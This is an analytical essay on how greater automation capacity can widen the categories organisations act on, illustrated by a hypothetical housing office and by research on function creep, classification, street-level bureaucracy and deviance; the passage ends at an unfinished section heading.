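# How automation capacity changes the categories organisations act on

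## What is a category, and in what ways can an organisation widen one?

Organisations act on people and events by sorting them into categories. A welfare agency treats someone as an overpaid claimant, a police force treats someone as a person of interest, an army treats someone as a legitimate target, and each label brings a set response. Staff can find and handle only so many cases in a year, which limits how often they apply each label. Computers, and now AI systems, can search records and score cases far more cheaply than people can. An institution with this extra capacity may find more of the cases it was already looking for, or it may begin to act on people it would previously have left alone. Criminologists call the second change net-widening when it involves measures of social control.

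*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into so they can do some kind of work with them. A category is one of these boxes, a class of people, acts or events that an organisation treats alike and attaches an action to.

Suppose a city owns 50,000 flats and lets them cheaply to tenants, who must live in them and may not let the whole flat to someone else for money. The city's housing office looks for illegally sublet flats. When it believes it has found one, it opens a case and sends the tenant a notice. The tenant then has thirty days to prove that she lives in the flat, or she loses it. The category is "illegally sublet flat" and the action is the notice. Suppose also that 1,000 of the flats really are illegally sublet.

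The extension of the category is the set of cases it covers in practice. Here that means every flat whose tenant would get a notice if the file reached a caseworker, including tenants who would get one by mistake. The rule's wording alone does not determine this set. Legal philosophers have debated this point since 1958 using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs the debate. H.L.A. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller answered that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working military truck that some patriots wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial.

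The housing office has both problems. A tenant who rents out her whole flat for a year and lives elsewhere is in the core, while a tenant whose nephew sleeps there most nights and pays towards the bills is in the penumbra. The case most like Fuller's truck is a tenant who spends six months nursing her mother in another town while a friend lives in the flat and covers the rent. Read literally, the rule probably applies to her, though few people would say it was meant for cases like hers. Somebody has to decide these cases, and if the decisions change, the extension changes even though the text of the rule does not.

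Capacity is the number of cases an organisation can detect, decide and follow up within a given time and budget. The caseworkers have time to read half of the files each year. Their threshold for opening a case is evidence that makes subletting more likely than not. In a typical year they open 500 cases, and 300 of those flats turn out to be sublet. The other 200 are false positives, cases the office acted on that do not belong to the category as the rule defines it. One might be the flat of a nurse on permanent night shifts whom the neighbours never see. The office's precision, the share of the cases it opens that belong to the category, is 300 out of 500, or 60 percent. Its reach, the share of all sublet flats that it finds, is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent.

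### Five changes in one office

Now the office buys software that goes through all 50,000 files, but the caseworkers keep their old standard of proof. They open 1,000 cases and confirm 600 sublets, so reach doubles to 60 percent while precision stays at 60 percent. The false positives also double, to 400, which harms 200 more innocent households. Greater reach alone does not widen the category, because the office would have sent every one of these notices before if the file had happened to come up.

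The same software gives each flat a score, an estimate of the probability that the tenant has sublet it. The office has been acting on scores above 50 percent. It now lowers the threshold to 20 percent, which adds 1,000 cases, of which 300 are sublets. In total it has opened 2,000 cases and found 900 of the 1,000 sublet flats. Precision has dropped to 45 percent, and there are 1,100 false positives. The wording of the rule is the same, but it now also covers a new kind of case, in which the only evidence against the tenant is one anonymous complaint. A manager who looked only at reach would see it rise from 60 to 90 percent and consider that a great success, but could not tell from that figure that the threshold had moved.

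In some systems, capacity and threshold are almost the same setting. If an agency ranks everyone by score and works down the list until the money runs out, the budget determines the threshold, and a larger budget lowers it without anyone having chosen a lower standard of evidence. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) models an agency of this kind that tries to find the people most in need of help. In the model, β is the share of the population that is truly worst-off, and α is the share that the agency can screen. These shares can differ, since an agency that wants to find the poorest 5 percent may have money to screen only 1 percent, or may have to screen 10 percent because its predictions are imperfect. The model defines the system's value as the probability that a person who is truly among the worst-off is selected, which is the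 same as reach.

The agency can raise this value in two ways. It can screen more people, which moves the line, or it can improve its predictions, which finds more of the right people among the same number screened. In the model, where the predictor explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than the target group contains, a small increase in capacity adds at least as much reach as an equally small increase in the variation explained. So an agency that cares about reach often has good reason to buy capacity first, costs permitting. However, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count false positives as harmless because the action they study is an offer of support. The housing office threatens people with eviction, so acting on the extra cases below the old line causes harm that the model leaves out.

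A substitute measure can widen a category in some respects and narrow it in others. The rule concerns who lives in the flat and who pays whom, and no database holds those facts. The electricity company does hold the name on each contract, so suppose the office begins to open a case whenever that name differs from the tenant's. The mismatch itself is close to certain, so in one sense the threshold is very high, but the inference from it to subletting is weak. The new measure brings in couples where the partner pays the bill, and widows who never changed the contract after their husbands died. It also misses some real sublets, because a careful tenant leaves the contract in her own name. The mismatch is ordinary evidence as long as a caseworker treats it as one clue among several. It becomes a substitute once it is enough on its own for a notice and nobody asks any more who lives in the flat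 and who pays whom.

The city council may instead rewrite the rule. The old text forbade letting the whole flat for money, and the new one also forbids having a paying guest for more than fourteen nights a year. A new definition is the easiest of these changes to see because it has a date, a text and usually a vote. Some households that were false positives under the old rule, such as a tenant with a long-staying lodger, become correct hits under the new one. Precision may therefore rise in the same year that the office starts to pursue people it used to leave alone.

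Lastly, the office may put its list to a new use. The benefits department asks for the addresses where the software has found signs of a second adult, to look for claimants who have not declared a partner. The flats and their scores are the same, but a record that once led to a question about a tenancy now leads to a question about income. The benefits department now has a new kind of suspect, people flagged by the housing software. A category includes the action attached to it, so a new action for people already on a list widens the category even if the list does not grow.

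There is a close parallel in medicine. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, explain that the number of people with a diagnosis can rise because doctors look harder for the condition, because a professional body lowers the cut-off on a test, or because the definition of the disease is widened to include milder forms. None of these requires more people to be ill.

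### Function creep

Critics of surveillance and data systems often call this kind of expansion function creep, meaning the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observes that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He formally defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

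In that definition, "proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so applying it requires some agreement about the system's purpose. A change is "imperceptibly transformative" when it looks like more of the same but is a change in kind. The housing office might answer one query from the benefits department, then send a monthly list, then open the whole database to it. Each step is small, but the city ends up with a benefit-fraud system that nobody approved. The change is "contestable" because people who noticed it could reasonably object, and Koops argues that calling something function creep is partly a demand for the debate that has not taken place. He places the concept close to several others, including reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, and the ratchet effect, in which a change is easier to make than to undo.

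Of the five changes in the housing office, function creep clearly covers new use if it develops gradually. It doesn't cover greater reach, or a new definition that the council debates and votes on in public, because such a change isn't imperceptible. Substitute measures and lower thresholds are harder to classify. A substitute measure could fit the formal definition if it slowly turned a search for sublets into a search for untidy paperwork. A lower threshold is what Markus Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In a rollback, the purpose of a surveillance power stays largely the same but the safeguards around it weaken, for instance when a lower degree of suspicion becomes enough. He distinguishes this from the creeping expansion of a power, and suggests that rollbacks attract less public attention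 because they are so technical.

A system can also keep its purpose but shift from supporting people towards controlling them, as Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*. The concept of function creep doesn't cover this change, which need not widen anything. Suppose the housing office used to write to tenants with lodgers and offer them a permit, and now sends the same tenants a warning. If it could always use both permits and warnings, it has become harsher without taking on new cases or a new purpose. This matters particularly for AI systems, where specification stability requires that a system's written specification keep picking out the same cases and keep the same consequences for them.

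Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects to treating creep as an exception. He argues that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, and that talk of creep implies somebody controlled the purpose to begin with. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes the opposite approach, requiring organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and barring further processing that is incompatible with them. Kornweitz replies that it is often unclear which purposes are compatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle in the name of national security. His objection to treating each new use as a surprise is fair, but new uses still need to be recorded, because even a routine change can bring in people who were safe from the system before. His objection does make it harder to fix a starting point for measuring change. The sensible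 baseline is what the organisation told its overseers when they approved the system, even if the software could do much more.

### What would count as evidence

The question is whether a lower threshold, a substitute measure, a new definition or a new use follows when an organisation's capacity grows, how often this happens, and by what route.

All five changes can increase the number of cases, so an increase is weak evidence of which one occurred. The records are better evidence, because each change tends to affect them differently.

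| Change | Does it widen the category? | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Greater reach | No | More cases, with the same rule, the same cut-off and the same quality of evidence in the files |
| Lower threshold | Yes | A changed setting in the software, or cases opened on thinner evidence |
| Substitute measure | Yes | Files that note the stand-in, such as the name on a bill, with no finding on the fact the rule names |
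| New definition | Yes | A dated amendment to the rule or the guidance |
| New use | Yes | A data-sharing agreement, or a new action that follows from an old flag |

The settings and files are often secret, so researchers have to work from results. They usually use the hit rate, the share of an organisation's searches that find what it was looking for. If officials search whenever the probability of a find exceeds some threshold, lowering the threshold adds weaker cases and should reduce the hit rate. A falling hit rate therefore suggests that officials are searching on weaker evidence, but it can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows why with a hypothetical example. In one group of drivers, each person has either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband. In another group, the chances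 are 1 percent or 50 percent. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10 percent, the hit rate will be 75 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, although the threshold is the same.

Comparing an office with its own past can mislead in the same way. The housing office's hit rate might fall from 60 to 45 percent because the office lowered its threshold, or because subletting tenants learned to hide the signs and strong cases became scarce. If the software improves in the same year that the office lowers its threshold, the better predictions may hold the hit rate steady and conceal the change. Simoiu and colleagues address this problem by estimating the threshold itself, with a statistical model that uses search rates and hit rates together. It is better still to use the actual cut-off in the software, where an outsider can see it.

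The order of events matters as much as the numbers. Dedyaev uses process tracing, which looks for evidence of a cause in the sequence of events, documents and decisions within a single case, and he reconstructs each system at two or more points in time. In the housing office, a researcher using this method would check whether the software came before the lower threshold and whether any memo connects them. A note that read "we have the staff now, so let us take the cases above 20 percent" would be strong evidence that the added capacity led the office to lower the threshold. If the council instead outlawed long-staying guests in March and bought the software in June to enforce the ban, the wish for a wider category came before the capacity. Sequence alone is not proof, since a housing shortage could have led the city both to buy the software and to widen the category. It helps to compare the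 office with one in a similar city that faced the same shortage but bought no software.

Some findings would count against the idea that capacity widens categories. For example, an office's caseload might double while the category's rule, cut-off and uses stay the same for years. Or an office might use the hours it has saved to telephone each tenant before sending a notice, so that the nurse on night shifts never gets one.

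## How do forms, records and caseworkers shape the categories institutions use?

Sociologists of classification argue that categories generally depend on the forms, registers, codes and software that people use to apply them, and on the staff who apply them. The housing office, for example, could change whom it acts on while keeping the same rule and threshold. Suppose its case form has a box for "tenant absent" but no space for the reason. The woman who is nursing her mother in another town then looks the same on file as a tenant who has moved away and lets the flat for profit. If the office adds a line for reasons to the form, some notices will stop.

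### What fits on the form

Bowker and Star found no working classification system that met their three conditions for an ideal one, and they doubt that such a system could exist. An ideal system sorts everything by a consistent principle, such as the date a letter arrived. Its categories do not overlap, and together they cover everything in the field. In practice, librarians who shelve by subject may still lock rare and pornographic books away separately. Doctors disagree about which patients have a controversial disease. Completeness can also be too expensive or awkward, as when a new species turns up on a valuable building site.

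Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that governments use to record what people die of. Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, presented the first version in 1893. A complete version would have been unusable. In 1927 a manual on deaths with several simultaneous causes listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Full instructions for the certificate would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Most doctors found the paperwork boring, and studies of death certificates repeatedly found that doctors had favourite categories, which varied by region.

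*The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) describes how a list like this eventually becomes infrastructure, something people rely on without noticing it. Other systems, including insurance payments and hospital databases, come to depend on the list. New doctors learn it as part of joining the profession, so it seems natural to them, and people forget the arguments behind it. In one of those arguments, about the start of life, Catholic countries wanted to count an embryo as equivalent to an infant, and Protestant countries were far less willing. Under a 1930 compromise, a baby had to have tried to breathe three times to count as an infant death rather than a stillbirth. The list also became hard to change. The conference that revised it in 1938 gave up many possible improvements so that new statistics would remain comparable with old ones and clerks could keep their working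 habits.

Bowker and Star also write that Bertillon's original list had some 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets then in use. If they are right, this is an early case of capacity setting categories, since the size of a sheet of paper limited how many causes of death a government could tell apart. But the fullest version of the list had 161 headings in 1893, and the first revision had 179 in 1900, so the original list did not reach the supposed limit. In his earlier paper, Bowker writes that the list stayed at 200 headings "for a long time" because a standard folio sheet had that many lines. This version fits better, since the entries he quotes from the 1938 edition have numbers as high as 197.

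However, Bowker cites no document in which the list's makers said they limited its length to fit the sheet, and they may also have kept it short so that statistics stayed comparable. Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith (2011), in *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death*, attribute the list's expansion to demand for greater detail, as people began to use it for illness, hospital indexing and medical billing as well as deaths. Paper size is a plausible limit on the early list, but nobody has shown that it was the decisive one.

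When a form has few lines, different kinds of death have to share a heading. Extra lines let officials split broad headings into narrower ones, so a bigger sheet would not necessarily have widened the categories. The United States offers a clearer case of capacity changing the count. Before 1968, coders there repeatedly tried and failed to record more than one cause per death. The practice became standard once a computer system took over selecting the underlying cause. Someone with diabetes who died of pneumonia could then appear in the statistics under both conditions. Statisticians could therefore routinely count "deaths involving diabetes", even though nobody had redefined diabetes.

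A form can also affect what people are willing to write on it. In 1927 the Dutch government arranged for doctors to report the true cause of death anonymously to the statistical service, while the family received a more socially acceptable diagnosis. According to Bowker, recorded deaths from syphilis and suicide in Amsterdam then rose considerably. The statistics captured more of the deaths that already belonged in these categories, without widening the categories themselves.

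### What counting does to the people counted

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that a government cannot tax or conscript people until it can tell who they are, where they live and what they own. He called this legibility. Local customs of naming and landholding varied too much for officials in a capital to follow, so states introduced permanent surnames, land registers and standard measures. These recorded only what the officials needed.

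One of Scott's examples is a French tax on doors and windows, which lasted into the twentieth century. Officials could count openings from the street far more easily than they could measure a house, and the count was a fair substitute for its size, used like the name on an electricity bill in the housing office. Households responded by building with fewer windows, and Scott held that this harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

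Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian, studied the decisions that must be made before anything can be counted. A clerk cannot count the unemployed until somebody has decided that a dismissed steelworker and a farm labourer with no winter work both count as unemployed. Such decisions can long outlive the conditions that produced them. Bowker cites Desrosières's example of occupational categories that arose in England, France and Germany in the nineteenth century and still underlay censuses, legal definitions and job descriptions in the 1990s.

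The French householders altered their houses to save money. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a deeper response, in which people come to understand themselves through the category experts put them in. They then behave differently, and the experts have to revise the category. Hacking called this a looping effect, and one of his main examples was multiple personality. The diagnosis was rare until the 1970s, then spread through North America as therapists, television programmes and other patients taught people what the condition looked like. Patients began to report more personalities each, and psychiatrists changed their descriptions to match.

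Looping makes widening harder to measure, because a category can also gain members when people change in response to it. Sometimes only their records change. Bowker and Star describe an American academic whose health insurance covered several therapy sessions a year. She and her analyst discussed which diagnosis to put on the form and chose "obsessive-compulsive", which was serious enough for the insurer and would not damage an academic career.

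People in South Africa under apartheid had far less room to negotiate. From 1950 until the system fell some forty years later, officials assigned people to one of four main groups: White, Black, Asian and Coloured, the official term for people of mixed race. A person's group determined where they could live, work, study and travel, and even which bus stop they could use. Bowker and Star found that officials relied on force, confused eugenics and borrowed anthropology, and improvised locally when people did not fit, although the government claimed the classification had a scientific basis. More than 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and the state rejected most of the appeals.

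Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to parents whom the state classed as white. When she was ten, her whites-only school expelled her because of how she looked, and the state reclassified her as Coloured. The following year parliament made descent the deciding test, and she became legally white again, though nothing about her or her parents had changed. Bowker and Star call the strain on a person whose life and official category conflict "torque". They see a milder form of it among tuberculosis patients whose release from a sanatorium depended partly on test results and partly on how well they bargained with their doctors.

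### How caseworkers decide what a rule means

Apartheid officials had to decide what "Coloured" meant each time they dealt with someone who did not clearly belong to one group. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials everywhere make such decisions. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as caseworkers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in how they hand out benefits or penalties. Chang and Brewer (2022) connect the idea to the late 1960s, when many people saw the American political system as elitist and unable to cope with events such as the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War.

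Lipsky's argument begins with officials having too little time and too few staff. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, give the example of a tax authority, which would need far more staff than it has to check every return in full. The rules also leave room for judgement. An inspector who finds that a building breaks the fire regulations must still decide whether the breach is serious enough to revoke the permit. Officials therefore ration their time by keeping people waiting, asking for another document, and examining some files closely and others only briefly. They also develop habits for telling quickly which files need attention. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, quote Lipsky's conclusion that officials' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

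When caseworkers have to ration their time, their capacity directly affects what a rule means. A housing caseworker with forty files to finish by Friday will probably close one about a tenant's nephew who sleeps in the flat most nights. After a few years, such cases fall outside the category in practice, and new colleagues learn that the office doesn't pursue them. If software frees up the caseworker's afternoons, she may start to open those files, or she may equally use the time to find out why a tenant is away. Lipsky thought that demand for public services tends to grow to meet supply, so extra staff rarely end the scarcity. The sociologist Kai Erikson suggested something similar about crime. Lipsky's theory explains why a change in capacity could shift a category's boundary, but it doesn't predict the direction.

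Officials and juries with discretion can make a harsh law milder in practice. In early nineteenth-century England a thief could in principle hang for stealing a loaf of bread, but Bowker and Star note that few juries would impose the maximum penalty. As the penal code became more severe, the category of people who could legally be hanged grew, yet executions fell sharply.

Discretion can also be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis describe how Dutch officials awarded student grants before computers arrived. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

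### From the counter to the software

The grants department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. Initially they stored records and printed the decisions that officials had made. As the computers took over more of the work, the department had to turn its officials' habits into explicit criteria. Bovens and Zouridis say this happened because automating one step of a process requires standardisation, and because the grant system had gradually broadened, which brought in more applicants. In that respect a wider category helped to create the demand for capacity, whereas critics of automation usually have the reverse order in mind.

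Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy. Officials may still see citizens, but they work through fixed fields and decision trees on a computer. They still have some freedom in how they fill in the fields, and an official who wants to help someone can enter the facts in whatever way produces the answer that person needs. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides most cases without an official, and discretion belongs to the designers who translate the law into code.

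Zouridis and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, computers made 77 percent of the decisions on child benefit applications in 2014, and that they decide about 90 percent of the 11 million income tax returns citizens submit each year. Fraud-risk rules select the remaining returns for officials to handle, so the software also determines which taxpayers get human attention.

The shift may be less complete than these figures imply. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that staff in system-level organisations kept some freedom to interpret cases, but that the computer systems hid it. This may be worse for an overseer than open discretion, because a file that an official has adjusted to fit looks like any standard case.

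The software can also affect the law. According to Zouridis and colleagues, governments adapt the law or harmonise its concepts where necessary, so that regulations match the algorithms as far as possible. Such changes redefine a category for technical reasons, and could narrow it as easily as widen it. Van Toorn, O'Neill and colleagues go further in *Automation* and argue that what data systems can do increasingly shapes what governments try to achieve. They add that automating one decision tends to create new tasks that an agency must also automate. They present both claims, which are plausible, as general tendencies and do not measure how often either occurs.

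Exceptions are harder to make when only a software designer can soften a rule. A caseworker who thinks a subletting rule was never meant for a daughter nursing her mother can close the file without telling anyone. Once software sends the notices, helping the daughter requires a change to the program. A designer has to hear of such cases, define them, add a field for them and decide what proof to require, and the exception then applies to every tenant who ticks the box. Managers may refuse such a general exception, even if they would have been happy to see one file closed. Designers never meet the tenants, so they are unlikely to notice the problem themselves, whereas supervisors who read the caseworker's files could learn from her exceptions where the rule fitted badly.

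A tenant can still appeal, but Zouridis and colleagues observe that the detailed regulations needed for automation leave judges less discretion too. Mistakes can also spread between agencies, because they reuse each other's data. The Dutch tax authority enters each person's official income in a national database, and other agencies use that figure for means-tested benefits. One design decision can therefore affect very many people, as it did in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

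Equipment can also exclude people, as when an iris scanner in effect narrows a category of residents to those whose eyes it can read. Maitreya Shah, who wrote *Automation* with van Toorn and colleagues, could not enrol in Aadhaar, India's digital identity programme, because his visual disability prevented the scanner from recognising his iris. He then had trouble accessing money, health care and government services.

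One advantage of automation is that a program will not give women smaller grants because they can sew, unless somebody writes that rule into the code, where an auditor could find it. Bovens and Zouridis wrote that technology had virtually perfected the implementation of the law. Programmed criteria may also keep a category steadier than a hundred caseworkers would, since no single official can quietly stretch it. But a designer can change the category for everyone at once. A manager who wanted the housing office to act at 20 percent instead of 50 would once have had to persuade every caseworker, but with automatic notices she only has to change a number.

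### Categories that nobody wrote down

All of this software follows rules that somebody wrote. In *Artificial intelligence and the state* (2025), Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues argue that AI breaks with that tradition. They use "AI" to mean artificial neural networks, which contain very large numbers of adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer for past examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features of the examples matter. Törnberg and colleagues compare this approach with the statistics that states have relied on since the nineteenth century. They hypothesise three shifts, but accept that real systems mix the two approaches.

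The shift from variables to patterns changes what officials look at. A statistician chooses variables in advance, such as age, income or occupation, and tests ideas about how they relate, while a network finds clusters in the data that may not match any existing concept. In the housing office, a statistician might compare the numbers of registered adults and bedrooms, while a network might group flats by some combination of lift use, parcel deliveries and repair requests, and the caseworkers might have no word for what those flats have in common. Governments can act on such patterns without a theory of the problem. Törnberg and colleagues mention a pilot programme in which a city used residents' Google searches about symptoms of food poisoning to choose which restaurants to inspect. The conventional approach is to require safe food handling beforehand.

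The shift from rules to associations changes how a case gets into the category. A conventional program applies if-then rules, so a designer can point to the rule that flagged a particular tenant. Nobody can write adequate rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, but a network can learn the task from many pictures with and without cats. The cats need not share any single feature, only overlapping similarities, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. If the housing office trained a network on the sublets its caseworkers had confirmed, the category would become "flats that resemble the ones we caught before". The office would carry its old search habits into the new system, and a tenant could get a notice because of a resemblance that has nothing to do with who lives in the flat.

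The shift from surveys to sensors changes where the data come from. In a survey, people answer the same questions on a particular occasion and know they are doing so. Phones, cameras and online services record people continuously, often without their knowledge. Törnberg and colleagues expect agencies that can analyse such data to face pressure to redesign their work to produce more of it. They also point to mundane systems that attract little controversy, such as one in Denmark that reads number plates to fine drivers whose vehicles violate local emission standards.

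Törnberg and colleagues conclude that learned categories are harder to contest. When an agency records race as a variable, however crudely, critics can attack the definition or demand that the agency stop using it. A network may produce the same discriminatory result through an unnamed combination of features that stands in for race. The researchers argue that officials cannot simply delete that combination, and that it can escape both anti-discrimination law and political debate. The people in the group may not know that it exists. Multiracial Americans were able to march on Washington in the 1990s over the census's racial categories because they had seen those categories on the form. Hacking's looping effect also depends largely on people knowing how others have classified them.

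The evidence for this claim is mixed. Törnberg and colleagues cite Amazon, which trained a hiring system on past applications and found that it had learned to prefer men, even though the company had removed gender from the data. People could discover the bias from the system's choices, although nobody had named the features that revealed an applicant's gender. Outsiders can test a public agency's software in the same way if the agency shows them its decisions broken down by group.

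In *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, Zajko (2023) doubts that AI has changed the basic problems in welfare. He argues that officials suspected claimants, made opaque decisions and punished poor people long before machine learning. By the mid-2000s, the Dutch authorities had an automated system that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. The rule was easy to understand, but it could presumably cast suspicion on a family that was careful with water.

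Zajko argues that where authorities use a system matters as much as how its algorithm works. The Dutch authorities used SyRI, which combined government records to flag possible fraud, on low-income or "problem" neighbourhoods. They kept its risk calculations secret, arguing that disclosure would help criminals. Rotterdam's machine-learning model scored welfare recipients on 315 variables, but outsiders managed to examine it despite its complexity. An external audit led the city to suspend the model in 2021, and the city later disclosed it to journalists when faced with possible court action under freedom-of-information law.

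Zajko grants that machine learning brings some new difficulties. Because it can model patterns across many variables, it encourages agencies to collect more data, and it is poorly suited to decisions that people are supposed to understand. He was writing when few welfare agencies had adopted AI, so his cases cannot show what happens once its use is widespread.

The Rotterdam and Amazon cases count against the strongest version of Törnberg and colleagues' claim, that nobody can contest a learned category. Secrecy is often the bigger obstacle, and agencies can keep simple rules secret too. But a claimant who can read a written rule can contest it on her own, whereas contesting Rotterdam's model took auditors and journalists with access to the system. Törnberg and colleagues also concentrate on networks that sort data. An agency can give a language model its rule in ordinary words, which again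 gives people a text to contest, but the text doesn't explain how the model applies the rule.

A widening category is especially hard to notice when an agency retrains a network, because retraining may not leave the kind of record that a new definition or a lower threshold does. If the housing office retrains its network on last year's cases, the category's boundary can move while the rule and the threshold stay the same. To detect this, the office would need to run a fixed set of old files through each new version and check which tenants would newly get a notice.

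## Why might a greater capacity to handle cases change what counts as a case?

Sociologists have suggested that institutions adjust their definitions to match the number of cases they can handle. Psychologists have found that people can unintentionally shift a category's boundary when the mix of cases they see changes. Both ideas could explain why a housing office with new software might start to suspect tenants it used to ignore. They rest on different evidence, though, and under some conditions each predicts a narrower category.

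### A quota of offenders

Kai Erikson argued in *Wayward Puritans* (1966) that the number of offences a community notices is "limited by the kinds of equipment it uses to detect and handle them". He used "equipment" to mean police officers, courts, prison cells, psychiatrists and hospital beds. This part of his argument is almost self-evident, since a town with one constable and two cells cannot lock up a hundred thieves.

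Erikson claimed that communities adjust their legal and psychiatric definitions until there are enough cases to fill the places available. For example, a mental hospital discharges patients sooner when its waiting list grows too long, and urges local practitioners to refer more people when empty beds start to lose it money. He expected that if the police ever contained most of the crimes they then dealt with, they would turn to behaviour that nobody had previously treated as deviant. He was building on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who in 1895 had imagined a society of saints where trivial faults cause the same scandal as crimes do elsewhere.

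Erikson also claimed that the amount of deviance in a community stays fairly constant over time. To check this against real records, he counted convictions in Essex County, Massachusetts, from 1651 to 1680. The county court dealt with almost every kind of misconduct, and neighbours readily reported each other. It fined a man for cursing a pig and a woman for wearing a silk hood.

| Period | Convictions per 100 residents | People convicted per 100 residents | People convicted, leaving out Quakers |
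|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–1655 | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
| 1656–1660 | 5.29 | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| 1661–1665 | 6.46 | 3.64 | 2.89 |
| 1666–1670 | 5.38 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 1671–1675 | 4.38 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 1676–1680 | 4.15 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

The conviction rate rose by half and then fell back, but the share of residents with at least one conviction hardly changed. The increase came from 51 Quakers, who received a total of 383 convictions, mostly for staying away from church. While the court pursued them, it convicted a smaller share of everyone else. Erikson suggested that the magistrates may have been too alarmed by the Quakers to bother with other matters, or that the commotion may have deterred other offenders.

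The flat line depends on population figures that Erikson called rough. If Essex County had 10 percent more residents in the early 1660s than he estimated, the rate for those years drops from 3.64 to 3.31. He also admitted that he had limited evidence for such an ambitious theory.

Erikson did not measure capacity, and the records contain even less evidence about it. The court entered 190 convictions in the first five years and 394 in the early 1660s, so it could evidently handle more cases than it did at first. The number of people it convicted doubled between the early 1650s and the early 1670s, as did the population. If the court could have convicted only a fixed number of people, the share of residents it convicted would have fallen as the county grew.

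### What happened when the prisons grew

Erikson's two claims are hard to tell apart when capacity stays the same. He assumed that it did, writing that the people and money a society assigns to deviance do not vary much. If capacity grows, the constancy claim implies that officials will still punish the same share of people, while the capacity claim implies that they will punish more.

State and federal prisons held roughly 100 of every 100,000 US residents for most of the half-century before Erikson's book. Soon afterwards the rate rose sharply, reaching about 500 by 2008, so his constancy claim does not hold as a general law. Daniel Patrick Moynihan drew heavily on Erikson in *Defining Deviancy Down* (1993) but conceded this point. He wrote that there may once have been an unchanging supply of cells that more or less determined the number of prisoners, but that the country was now building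 prisons "at a prodigious rate".

The capacity claim has more support, because the number of prisoners rose with the number of cells. But many states held far more prisoners than their prisons were built for, which suggests that construction was often catching up with sentencing. In 2014 the US National Research Council attributed the growth since 1980 mainly to longer sentences and to courts sending a larger share of arrested people to prison. Longer sentences increase the number of prisoners even if no more people are sent to prison, so a fivefold increase in prisoners does not mean that the category of people who deserve prison became five times as wide. More cells made the growth possible, but we cannot tell from the totals alone whether officials changed their definitions to fill the cells.

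### When there are too many cases

Moynihan, a US senator who had worked on mental health and family policy, considered the opposite problem. He argued that since the 1960s Americans had faced more deviance than they could "afford to recognize", and had responded by no longer counting some of it as deviance. He described three ways this happened.

The first redefinition was well-meant. In 1955 New York's state mental hospitals were overflowing, with 93,314 adult residents. Doctors had just found a tranquilliser that helped many severely ill patients. The federal government later planned 2,000 community centres to care for people outside hospital, but helped pay to build only 482. By 1992 the hospitals had 11,363 residents, and Moynihan complained that people now described former patients sleeping in doorways as lacking affordable housing.

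He called the second kind opportunistic, because organisations that gain money or prestige from managing a problem have reason to present it as normal. His example was the growth of single-parent families, though many people would deny that these were ever deviant. In the third kind, people get used to things. The murder of seven Chicago gangsters in 1929 shocked the country and became a legend. In 1992, a newspaper reported the execution of three people in a Bronx flat at the bottom of an inside page.

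Of these examples, only the hospital one involves an organisation that ran out of places, and overcrowding was just one reason officials emptied the wards. They also believed that the new treatment would work. In the Bronx case, the police still treated the killings as murder, but the public paid less attention to them. City Journal's *Defining Deviancy Up* also described signs that New York was becoming stricter about minor misconduct. The police were cracking down on truants and on "squeegee men", who cleaned drivers' windscreens uninvited and asked for money. They did this while they had many murders to solve, which suggests that overload does not always narrow an institution's categories.

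Still, the mechanism is plausible for offices that ration their time, as Lipsky described. Suppose a housing office hires more staff and starts to pursue cases it had learned to ignore, such as a tenant's nephew sleeping over. This widens the category in practice, but may only restore it to what it was before the office was overloaded. Moynihan thought definitions could widen as well as narrow.

### Programmes that were meant to replace prison

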